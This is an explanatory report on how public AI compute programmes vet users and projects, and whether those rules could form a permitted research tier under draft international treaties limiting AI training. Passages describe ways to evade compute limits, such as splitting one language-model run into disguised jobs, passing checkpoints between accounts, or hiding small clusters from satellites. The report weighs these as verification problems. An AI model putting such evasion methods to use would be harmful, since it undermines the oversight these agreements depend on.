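# Access and vetting rules of public AI compute programmes, and whether they could define permitted research computing under an AI agreement

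## Public AI computing and the question of permitted use

Public AI computing programmes give time on large computers to people who could not easily pay for it, mostly university researchers and small firms. A government buys the machines or persuades companies to contribute some, and a public body decides who may use them, for which project and for how long. Each award, or allocation, is a fixed amount of computing that a named project may use over a fixed period. Allocations are usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the kind of chip used for most AI training, reserved for one hour.

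Under proposals for an international limit on AI training, public AI compute programmes could also help define permitted research computing. If states agreed to stop the largest training runs, they would have to specify what computing researchers could still use. The programmes already have rules for admitting users, reviewing projects and capping awards. Officials wrote them to share scarce machines fairly and comply with funding law, so it is uncertain whether the rules would satisfy a treaty inspector.

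### Why governments supply computing

The main argument for public AI computing is that it would widen access. In 2020 the US Congress ordered a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) described an "access divide". Much AI research needs large datasets and a great deal of computing, and researchers outside rich technology companies and universities often have neither. The Task Force thought this limited both the range of ideas in the field and the number of people working in it. It also expected wider access to help with auditing, testing and AI safety. It estimated that the NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, of which $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources.

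That diagnosis did not change under the new administration. The National Science Foundation (NSF) wrote in 2026, when it announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, that access to AI infrastructure "remains highly uneven across the nation".

Japan's reasons have more to do with independence. *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies, cites a need to rely less on foreign AI and to build models with a deep understanding of Japanese language and culture. The entry also says that as demand for generative AI grew, ABCI could not supply enough computing in time, and its role shifted towards national priorities and support for startups. Such shortages explain much about access rules, because programmes have to choose which applicants to turn down.

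### The four programmes

NAIRR has run as a pilot since January 2024. NSF leads it, and it combines university and federal machines with services from more than 25 private-sector partners, by NSF's count. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. A new operations centre in San Diego, with $35 million over five years, is meant to turn the pilot into a lasting service.

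The EU and its member states jointly buy and run supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which offers computing time via its AI Factories. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three application routes, called access modes, each with its own limits and reviews: Playground for newcomers and small firms, Fast Lane for medium-sized requests from small firms, and Large Scale for work that needs more than 50,000 GPU-hours.

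The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists two machines in Britain's programme of the same name, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. It also describes two main access routes. The Gateway route is for researchers from universities, industry and other UK organisations, and the Rapid Access route is for UK-registered small and medium-sized organisations.

ABCI, the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, is Japan's national AI computer. The research institute AIST operates it with money from the economy ministry. The third version of ABCI has been in full operation since January 2025 and has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. National institutes, universities and startups have priority access.

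### One project from application to final report

Suppose a hydrology group at an American state university wants to train a model that forecasts river floods from satellite images. The group would follow the procedure that Michael and Middelkoop (2025) explained to applicants in September 2025 in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*.

The eligibility check comes first and is quick. The work must have an AI component. The lead researcher and every other user must work through an eligible organisation with a physical base in the United States. Citizenship matters only for machines with citizenship requirements. Applicants must use an institutional email address.

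The group does not yet know how much computing it needs, so it begins with a start-up allocation, a small award on one machine for up to three months. This requires only an online form and a review of two weeks or less. In the test, training the model once takes 100 GPU-hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The group plans to train it 80 times with different settings and data, which would take 8,000 GPU-hours. It adds 2,000 for mistakes and asks for 10,000 in total.

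The full proposal is at most three pages long. It covers the scientific goal, the computing estimate, the support the group will need and the team, listing every member, including students. At least two reviewers read it in a roughly monthly round. They assess its fit with the programme's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility and need for NAIRR's resources, as well as the team's experience and the computing estimate.

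Reviewers check the compute estimate closely, and Michael and Middelkoop compare them to someone grading a maths problem. In their example of a weak request, the applicants wanted 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100 chips per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. They cited earlier experiments of between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but showed no arithmetic connecting those figures to the total. Catching this protects the programme from waste, but none of the six criteria directly concerns how capable the finished model might be.

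A successful proposal goes to a matching committee with a representative from each resource provider, the centres and companies that supply the machines or services. The committee can change the amount or the machine requested. Here it drops the spare hours and gives the group 8,000 GPU-hours on H100s at a university supercomputer centre. The group hears within three months of applying. Setting up accounts and access at the centre takes another one to three weeks. NAIRR posts the lead researcher's name, the project's title and abstract, and the award on its website.

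The group then has up to twelve months to use its GPU-hours. Its members log in remotely and submit jobs. Scheduling software starts each job when enough chips are free and deducts the hours used from the group's balance. If the hours run out early, the group can apply for a supplement. It files brief progress reports and a final report, and it must share its results openly.

Other programmes shorten or lengthen these steps. EuroHPC's Playground mode is first come, first served and gives access within two working days. Programmes generally use a simple form for small requests and a demanding review for large ones, as the NAIRR Task Force recommended in 2023.

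### From GPU-hours to training compute

Awards come in GPU-hours, whereas proposed limits on AI training usually come in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"), and the total FLOP that go into training a model are its training compute. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or of a whole machine. No real training run keeps a chip at its top speed, because chips wait for data and for each other, and the share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. With these terms an award converts as follows:

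training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format in AI work. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one chip in one hour performs

1 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

Training the flood model once, at 100 GPU-hours, therefore takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, and the whole allocation could supply about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

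The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and number format. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculated that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. They assumed 50% utilisation, which they called realistic but optimistic, and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the same chips need about 18 days. An agreement would have to fix a counting rule. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower a developer's count.

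The amount of computing in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. In September 2025 the NAIRR pilot offered several generations of Nvidia processor, and in one of the sample requests that Michael and Middelkoop praise, the applicants found an H100 roughly twice as fast as an A100 for their model. It is therefore hard to tell how much training compute an award of 8,000 GPU-hours provides without knowing the chip. To compare whole machines, analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined speed. ABCI's peak of 6.2 exaflops (6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic is about 6,300 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the number of chips it has.

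Finally, GPU-hours count the time chips are reserved, including when they sit idle while researchers fix a bug. Researchers also use some of those hours to run finished models or simulations, which involves no training. Converting a whole award into FLOP therefore shows how much training it could support at a given utilisation, but the project may do far less.

### What a permitted-use tier is

The chips that train the most advanced AI models can also train flood-forecasting models, so an agreement against large training runs could not ban the chips without preventing both. A permitted-use tier is the computing that such an agreement would still allow under stated conditions. Those conditions might concern a training run's size, purpose or methods, the people involved, or the computer's location.

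Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who regard superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, drafted a full treaty along these lines. It leaves training below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted and requires approval and monitoring above that. It generally bans training above 10^24 FLOP but allows for exemptions in fields such as medical technology. It also encourages research on specific applications such as climate modelling.

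Public research machines could hardly be exempt from such a system. The draft extends monitoring to any connected set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, and its examples include every supercomputer. If inspectors cannot establish that chips are not being used for prohibited work, the operator must switch them off. A research centre would therefore need some recognised way to show that its work is allowed, or the flood project would stop along with everything else on the machine. There is also a diplomatic reason to allow such work, because Scher and colleagues count the continued use of AI chips under supervision as an incentive for states to join.

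One objection is that permitted computing keeps dangerous hardware in working order, so a state that decided to break the agreement could start prohibited training sooner than one that had to build a chip industry first. Scher and colleagues accept this. They considered destroying existing chips but decided that the extra delay was not clearly worth the loss, because they think tracking chips and checking their use is feasible. If they are wrong about the checking, the case for a generous tier is much weaker.

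Even harmless work can be hard to classify. Training the flood model once takes far less than 10^22 FLOP. But the draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which researchers train a model repeatedly to find the best settings. If the group's 80 trainings count as one search, they total 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is just inside the monitored band, and the project needs an international inspector's approval.

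### Vetting a user and verifying a use

Vetting a user means establishing who the person is and what project they propose, whereas verifying a use means establishing what the chips did. Almost every check in the flood group's year was vetting. The programme confirmed an employer and an email address, and reviewers read a plan and judged whether the team could carry it out.

Now suppose that the group, or someone with a student's password, uses the 8,000 GPU-hours to train a single general-purpose language model. The approved proposal and the public abstract would not change, and the balance would fall by the same 8,000 hours. The scheduler's records might help a little, since one enormous job looks different from 80 small ones. But a developer can pause a long training run, save the partly trained model and resume later, so 80 jobs of twelve and a half hours on eight chips could be 80 flood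 experiments or one language model trained in 80 stages. The final report would not settle which it was, because the group writes it.

Verification needs evidence from the machine. Scher and colleagues list on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips themselves. The operator could also declare each workload, and inspectors could have some declared jobs rerun to check whether the results match. Rerunning would be a serious test for the flood group, because a language-model job would not reproduce the results of a declared flood experiment. Most of these methods are far from routine. Scher and colleagues say research on AI verification is at an early stage, and expect current chips to need either continuous on-site monitoring or disconnection until remote methods mature.

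Vetting would still have a place in a treaty. Under the same draft, a developer who wants to train above 10^22 FLOP must first submit all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing. NAIRR also reviews projects in advance, but its three-page project description reveals far less than the code and data would.

The two kinds of check also have to satisfy different people. A programme manager vetting an applicant wants to know whether that person will make good use of a scarce machine, and can usually rely on a university to confirm who works there. Under a treaty, the party under suspicion may be the country hosting the machine, and a rival government would have little reason to accept the approval of a committee appointed by that country.

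## What draft AI agreements would allow research facilities to do

No agreement limiting the size of AI training runs is in force, so the rules research machines might face exist only in drafts. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft in November 2025. None of its fifteen articles exempts universities, public computing programmes or scientific computing. A research centre would come under the same rules as a company, with some room to make exceptions for particular kinds of work.

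### Approval for training runs

Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that training at 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins, costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, training at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000, which many research grants could cover.

Training runs between those two limits need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse or demand changes. This applies in every member state, so a run on Isambard-AI in Bristol would need American and Chinese consent, but British officials would have no vote on it. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision. Since NAIRR allocations last at most twelve months, a slow decision could use up much of a group's time on the machine. Once training starts, the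 Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate, can demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities.

The draft sets a stricter limit for models that already exist, which matters to universities because many academic groups adapt openly released models rather than train their own from scratch. It counts any further training of a model made before the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Nobody can recall those already released, but inspectors can try to stop large modifications. A university could keep using such a model and adapt it freely below 10^22 FLOP, but it would need approval for adaptations between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

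The draft grants exceptions by activity. Its inspectorate may make special arrangements for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. Some of these arrangements could permit supervised training above 10^24 FLOP. Others could create a presumption of approval for training in the monitored band, and this presumption is the closest the draft comes to a research tier. Flood forecasting could plausibly be added, but the exception would apply to company and university data centres alike, and it would not cover the other projects on a university's machine.

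*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but a procedure that would suit researchers better. It treats 30 days without a response from the inspectorate as approval. The inspectorate can extend that period as often as it likes, although governments can appeal against excessive delays. Exceptions need a two-thirds majority on a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including Britain and France, have seats on it, and Japan could be elected. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only two members.

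### Where research chips could stand

Unlike the limit on training runs, which would affect individual projects, the limit on chips would affect whole buildings. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have a fast network between them or work together on a task. Their combined memory counts too, so slower chips with a lot of memory can also exceed the limit. A computer science department with three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed it, even if each server belonged to a different professor.

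Each government would have 120 days to register all such clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. A university that wanted to move chips would need approval, and the inspectorate would need 14 days' notice. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

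An appendix sets out a schedule for the search for clusters. Inspectors would start with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest sites would take up to two years, which appears to conflict with the 120 days in the main text. The search would reach research organisations around day 100. Scher and colleagues expect governments to have ready access to records of academic purchases, which would make these organisations easy to find.

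The very large sites could stay where they are and accept monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of secure facilities, though their owners could keep using them remotely. A university with a few dozen chips in a basement would have to send them away. Public research centres would be an obvious destination, since they already have staff, cooling and systems for remote users. The appendix has no explicit rule for sites between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, such as ABCI, but the commentary on the main text generally allows large data centres to stay in place.

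Inspectors could also restrict how a machine runs. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slowing the connections would be one way to prevent training. It would also hinder large scientific simulations, which divide a problem among many chips that constantly exchange results. Restricting a machine to 64-bit arithmetic would do less harm to that work. Climate simulations have traditionally relied on 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer and would be slow on such a machine. A national centre under this restriction might keep its simulations but still lose projects like the flood group's, which need both the AI chips and low-precision arithmetic.

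The inspectorate can vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A supercomputer centre that mostly runs simulations could make a good case for lighter inspection under the first criterion. Scher and colleagues had intelligence agencies and armed forces in mind for the second, and they warn that states might see unequal treatment as unfair.

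### Is 16 H100s too low?

One reader of the draft thought unmonitored clusters could be allowed up to 64 H100s. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. The reader calculated that 16 H100s, at 50% utilisation, would need almost 2,000 years to match them. A cluster of 64 would still need about 50 years, even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. That limit would allow eight standard servers, so many university departments could keep their machines.

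The disagreement is mostly about what the cluster should be unable to do. The draft aims to prevent training at 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less than the reader's figure. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24, long enough that somebody might notice the run. On the same assumptions, 64 H100s would take about six months. The draft uses 10^24 because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system needs, and because better algorithms get more out of each operation. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

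That is a reasonable defence of a low limit, but the limit would be hard to enforce. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden facility can get before the usual methods of detection fail. Satellites can reliably detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need around 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and at 100 the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container. The paper cites a classifier for satellite images that found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. The smallest of the four was labelled as a small university cluster.

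A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s is therefore hard to find, and according to Scher and colleagues it could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than twelve days. By comparison, allowing a university with good purchase records to have 64 chips rather than 16 would add little risk. The limit would most restrict the owners who are easiest to find. One compromise would be to register and occasionally inspect university clusters of between 16 and 64 chips, without making the universities move them.

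### Restrictions on the content of research

Limits on computing alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in a little over four years:

3^4.2 ≈ 100

By then, the training that the agreement bans would fall within the range that requires no permission. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

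Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research itself. It covers four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing needed;
- methods of spreading training across many places, if they would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the FLOP limits;
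- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division of the inspectorate would sort such work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. These rules apply at any scale, so an experiment on a single chip could break them even though its training would use far less than 10^22 FLOP.

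The most awkward provision for public programmes is a ban on assistance, which would bar governments from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, or providing controlled chips for it. If NAIRR gave a prohibited project an allocation, the United States would have supplied the computing itself, which is more direct involvement than failing to stop a company that broke the rules in secret. Reviewers who now assess whether a project is feasible would also have to check whether the agreement allows its subject.

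The draft would allow many applied projects. It encourages work in medicine, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, provided the work does not advance general capabilities. Article VIII would allow the flood group to train its model with established methods.

But suppose the group designs a new kind of network for satellite images. Its 80 training runs together use slightly more than 10^22 FLOP, and above that level the draft permits only techniques on an approved list. MIRI expects monitored projects to be able to use algorithms that existed before the agreement, while inspectors would flag anything newer. One article of the draft encourages applied research like this, but another would block it unless the inspectorate added the technique to the list or granted an exception for the field. Someone would have to request either change and wait for a decision.

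Research on AI methods would fare much worse. Suppose a project aimed to develop a training method that halves the computing needed for language models, which is about eight months of progress at the historical rate. The draft gives no number for what counts as a dramatic reduction, and a reviewer would have to decide before the experiment, when even the researchers would not know the size of the improvement. The research division could answer questions about the boundary, but a cautious programme would send it many.

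Work on training one model across several distant computing centres would also raise questions, because the same technique might help someone train a model outside monitored facilities. A Japanese-language model of the kind ABCI was partly built to support would be easier to approve if its developers used established methods and stayed below 10^24 FLOP. Safety evaluations are on the list of possible exceptions, but some other safety research would raise questions, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for other things.

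The companion draft is broader still. Its Article VIII restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient, however small the gain. It also covers all AI approaches other than machine learning, and training methods for ordinary consumer hardware. The text has no exception for applied research. Because its definition of frontier methods includes the selection of training data, even a better way of filtering Japanese text could be restricted.

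These restrictions conflict with one of the main reasons for building public computing. The NAIRR Task Force wanted a wider range of ideas in AI, but Article VIII is meant to restrict new ideas about how to train general-purpose models. A permitted-use tier could protect the use of AI in the sciences fairly well, but not all the AI research that these programmes now support.

Checking compliance would also be harder in universities than in a few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, while roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They propose interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment, and resident auditors from the United States and China in high-risk organisations. They expect most researchers to obey the law. Still, many users of public machines belong to the larger group of conference attendees,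 and their experiments are small.

### What the other proposals would limit

MIRI's figures are at the strict end. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found thresholds in four. The other four focus on verification methods and don't set numbers. The four with thresholds are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025). The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, with notes on the proposals' own provisions.

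| Proposal | Ban above | Lower threshold | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | The draft has the same figures. Approval and monitoring apply above 10^22 FLOP, and monitored facilities above 16 H100-equivalents. |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | The paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny". |
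| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s | Koopmanschap and Barten classify the lower threshold as licensing. Changes that increase a model's capabilities also need a licence. |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s | The caps agree. The table's authors call the lower threshold licensing, but the provision on compute accounting requires reporting. |

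Two entries in the table are uncertain. The table shows a ban for the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but the passage that gives the number describes closer scrutiny. A ban is an understandable reading, since the paper is about stopping runs above a threshold and Koopmanschap is an author of both works. The difference would matter a great deal to a research centre planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would also matter to the centre whether the lower threshold in *Keep the Future Human* meant filing a report or waiting for a licence.

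The thresholds for bans differ by a factor of 1,000, and so do the lower thresholds. Proposals have not become consistently stricter or looser over time. *Taking control* (2023) already recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. It also recommended that developers show evidence of safety above some lower compute level.

For universities, the lower threshold matters most. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt any training that costs less than about $10 million at MIRI's price. Hardly any academic project would need permission, so a special tier for them would have little use. If the threshold were 10^22 FLOP, a special tier would give thousands of ordinary projects a routine procedure instead of an international inspection.

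A speed threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is about the combined peak speed of 100 H100s, so if it applied to machines, most national research computers would need a licence even if none of their projects needed one. The limits in *Keep the Future Human* apply to the speed at which an AI model runs, so a large computer could stay below them if many small projects shared it.

### A research tier built from existing parts

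The draft by Scher and colleagues does not mention NAIRR, the EuroHPC AI Factories, the UK's AI Research Resource or ABCI. The policies that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the eight proposals do not include a category for research facilities either. Several of those policies would still fit together. The arrangement described below combines these parts in the strongest version they seem to allow, and is not an existing proposal.

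The tier would start with a register of facilities. All eight proposals include some kind of register. Koopmanschap and Barten find a register of chip locations in seven of them, and the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a global registry of computing supply. A government would enter a public machine as a research facility and add the programme's access rules to the usual details about chips. Inspectors would confirm the entry and monitor the machine as they would any other large cluster.

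According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both include licences for developers or users, and two proposals would require computing providers to verify their customers' identities. Public compute programmes already collect much of the information needed for this. A research group might receive a licence with its allocation and lose it for using the machine for anything other than the approved work.

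Training in the monitored band would then be approved by default if the project belonged to an accepted field, which the exceptions in the MIRI draft provide for. The companion draft's 30-day rule would set a deadline, ideally without its unlimited extensions. Projects on AI methods would first need a ruling from the inspectorate's research division.

The most useful addition would be a meter in the hardware. The website of *Keep the Future Human* describes hardware that permits a user only a set amount of training, after which the user needs new permission. This resembles an allocation, except that the chips would stop when the amount ran out. The limit could also be set in FLOP, the unit the agreement uses, so nobody would have to convert it from GPU-hours.

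In this system, the flood group would apply to its national programme much as it does now. The programme would check the group's members, assess the project and issue a licence for, say, 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would have 30 days to object, and could later pick a few of the 80 training runs and rerun them. If the group had secretly trained a language model, the metered compute limit would have kept the model small, and a rerun might expose the false declaration.

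Just 84 allocations of this size are enough to exceed 10^24 FLOP. Several groups could pass a partly trained model from one account to the next, each staying within its own limit, and together train a model that the agreement bans. To prevent this, compute use would have to be tracked for each model as well as each user. Inspectors could ask for a model's checkpoints (copies saved during training), as the MIRI draft already allows, and check what each training run had started from. This would take considerable work at a centre with hundreds of projects, and it would depend on finding the relevant files.

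Research machines have some advantages for inspectors. They are few, their locations are public, and many of their users intend to publish their work. They also hold fewer commercial secrets than a company's data centre, although inspectors would need to take care with medical data and unpublished results. But users come and go, students share accounts, and a government that wanted to cheat would have its own experts and chips in one place. The research tier would therefore be credible only with the same physical monitoring as other large clusters. It would give researchers faster approval without relaxing the checks on what the chips do.

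### Steps before a ban

The political conditions for a full agreement were missing when MIRI wrote its draft. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support. However, MIRI notes that OpenAI was planning to develop an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems became widespread, restrictions on research would be harder to verify, because violating them would no longer require many human experts.

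Scher and colleagues also describe a hypothetical scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement gradually, building on their 2024 understanding that restricted AI control over nuclear weapons. The two governments would first make limited declarations about chips and research. They would then exchange confidential information about important AI systems and data centres, including their locations, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a ban and test ways to check how chips are used only after these steps.

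In this scenario, countries begin sharing computing before the ban. In the second stage, they pool resources so that each could benefit from AI without building a complete programme of its own. In the third, governments invest in shared research infrastructure. The scenario does not specify who would be given access or on what terms.

Governments could use existing public machines even earlier, to practise inspections. Two governments could each open one research computer to the other's inspectors, who would try to establish what the chips had done during a month of ordinary projects. If the inspectors could not tell 80 flood experiments from one language model even when the operator cooperated and had no commercial secrets to protect, they would be unlikely to manage it in a company's data centre.

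## The US National AI Research Resource: eligibility and project review

A US research tier would probably start from NAIRR's rules, because NAIRR already reviews AI projects for machines at several universities. Those rules have mostly become more generous since January 2024. Projects may last longer and cover more subjects, and small requests have a separate fast route.

### From a two-year pilot to an operations centre

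The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations with members in the NAIRR Pilot, described the pilot as a two-year programme beginning on 24 January 2024. The first call for projects was narrow. It sought work on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and closed on 1 March (Dillon, 2024). Six national supercomputers took part, including two at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin (TACC, 2024). In its early instructions, the NAIRR Pilot expected projects to finish within six months.

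An open call followed in May 2024. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's page *NAIRR Program* lists a twelve-month project term and thirteen focus areas, including AI safety, cancer treatment and water infrastructure. By September 2025 the programme had replaced these with six broader areas. Safety is no longer a separate area, and the closest is research on AI methods that help scientific discovery and improve "interpretability, security and trust". Reviewers may also consider projects outside the six areas, so the list excludes very little. Still, the first call shows that the programme can select projects by subject when the government wants it to, as an agreement restricting some kinds of AI research would require.

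NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run an operations centre, counted just over 400 research teams and educators in the pilot's first 18 months. A year later the total was about 900. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won the bid. It will run the centre with TACC for five years on a budget of $35 million.

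MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that NAIRR still has no permanent status, and that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it in law. NSF will review the operations centre after 24 months, and later funding depends on the centre's performance, NAIRR's priorities and the money available. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software, therefore overstates how secure the programme is. A treaty that relied on NAIRR's rules would depend on a programme that could lose its funding.

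### Who may apply

The ALCF page lists the eligible organisations:

- universities and other academic institutions;
- non-profit organisations;
- federal agencies and federally funded research centres;
- state, local and tribal agencies;
- startups and small businesses with federal grants.

Large AI companies are not on the list, but *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) adds that other kinds of organisation, "such as commercial entities", may be eligible. Leaving large AI companies off the list would still help an inspector, because the companies most able to build a frontier model mostly have to use their own chips. However, a startup with a small federal grant can apply regardless of what else it is building.

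Everyone on a research project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, so eligibility depends more on the organisation's location than on the person's nationality. A foreign doctoral student at an American university can normally join a project, but an American whose only post is at a European university cannot. The rule for courses is stricter about where people are, requiring every teacher and student to be physically based in the United States.

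Only a few machines require citizenship. Dahan and colleagues note that these include some at access-restricted federal facilities. Proposals list each member's name, title and employer partly so that providers can apply such rules. Providers may also set other conditions, so a project can qualify for NAIRR and still be ineligible for the machine it requests.

These rules suit a programme that American taxpayers fund. They would be less useful in a treaty, because the draft by Scher and colleagues makes each government responsible for the chips on its territory, whoever uses them. Inspectors would find the list of names and employers useful, but they could infer little from a person's citizenship about what that person planned to train.

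### What reviewers read

NAIRR now has four kinds of request: full research requests, start-up projects, courses, and Deep Partnerships. In Deep Partnerships, selected providers, mostly companies, work closely with a research team. Full research requests get the most thorough general review.

Roughly one of the proposal's three pages is for the scientific goal and another is for the computing estimate. Dahan and colleagues warn applicants not to write it like a grant proposal, because reviewers want to know whether the group can start using the machine immediately. NAIRR leaves much of the judgement about the science to funding agencies. Projects without a merit-reviewed grant can apply, but reviewers then look more closely at the science, according to Granted's copy of the official call.

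At least two reviewers assess each request, and the number depends on the request's size and complexity. Reviewers have used nearly the same six criteria since the pilot began. The table shows what an inspector under an AI agreement could learn from the answer to each criterion.

| Criterion | What applicants provide | Possible use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the focus areas | The scientific goal and the area it belongs to | The subject, in the applicants' own words |
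| Readiness and near-term progress | A timetable and evidence that the team can start at once | The months in which to expect the work |
| Technical feasibility | Methods, models, datasets and software | A plan to compare with a list of permitted techniques |
| Need for NAIRR's resources | Reasons for wanting these machines or this support | Very little |
| Knowledge and experience of the team | Each member's role and relevant experience | Names, employers and technical skills |
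| Estimate of resources | An amount, with the arithmetic behind it | A rough ceiling on training compute, if the chip is known |

The third and sixth answers would help an inspector most. For example, applicants describe how they will spread the work across chips, which could reveal a plan for a single large training run. But reviewers ask for this description to judge whether the plan will work. A group that proposed a dangerous model with a sound method and a careful estimate could satisfy all six criteria, and although reviewers might object anyway, the criteria would not require them to.

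Companies that contribute resources sit on the matching committee, but applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask the programme to hide their proposals from those companies. Under an AI agreement, a similar option might reassure researchers who do not want foreign inspectors to read their unpublished work, but inspectors would find it hard to approve a project without seeing the proposal.

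According to ALCF, requests received by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of that month, but Dahan and colleagues allow up to three months, including matching. Their figure is more recent and safer to plan with. If inspectors then took the 30 days that the companion treaty draft allows, a group might wait four months before it could set up its accounts.

### A sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours

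The sample requests show the reviewers' priorities better than the criteria do. Michael and Middelkoop label one request excellent. Its applicants plan to train a model 200 times and ask for 50,000 GPU-hours at Purdue University and 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi chips, an alternative to Nvidia's processors, at the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

| Task | Training runs | GPU-hours | Gaudi hours |
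|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | 40 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Generalisability | 40 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Efficient transformers | 100 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Scalability tests | 20 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 200 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

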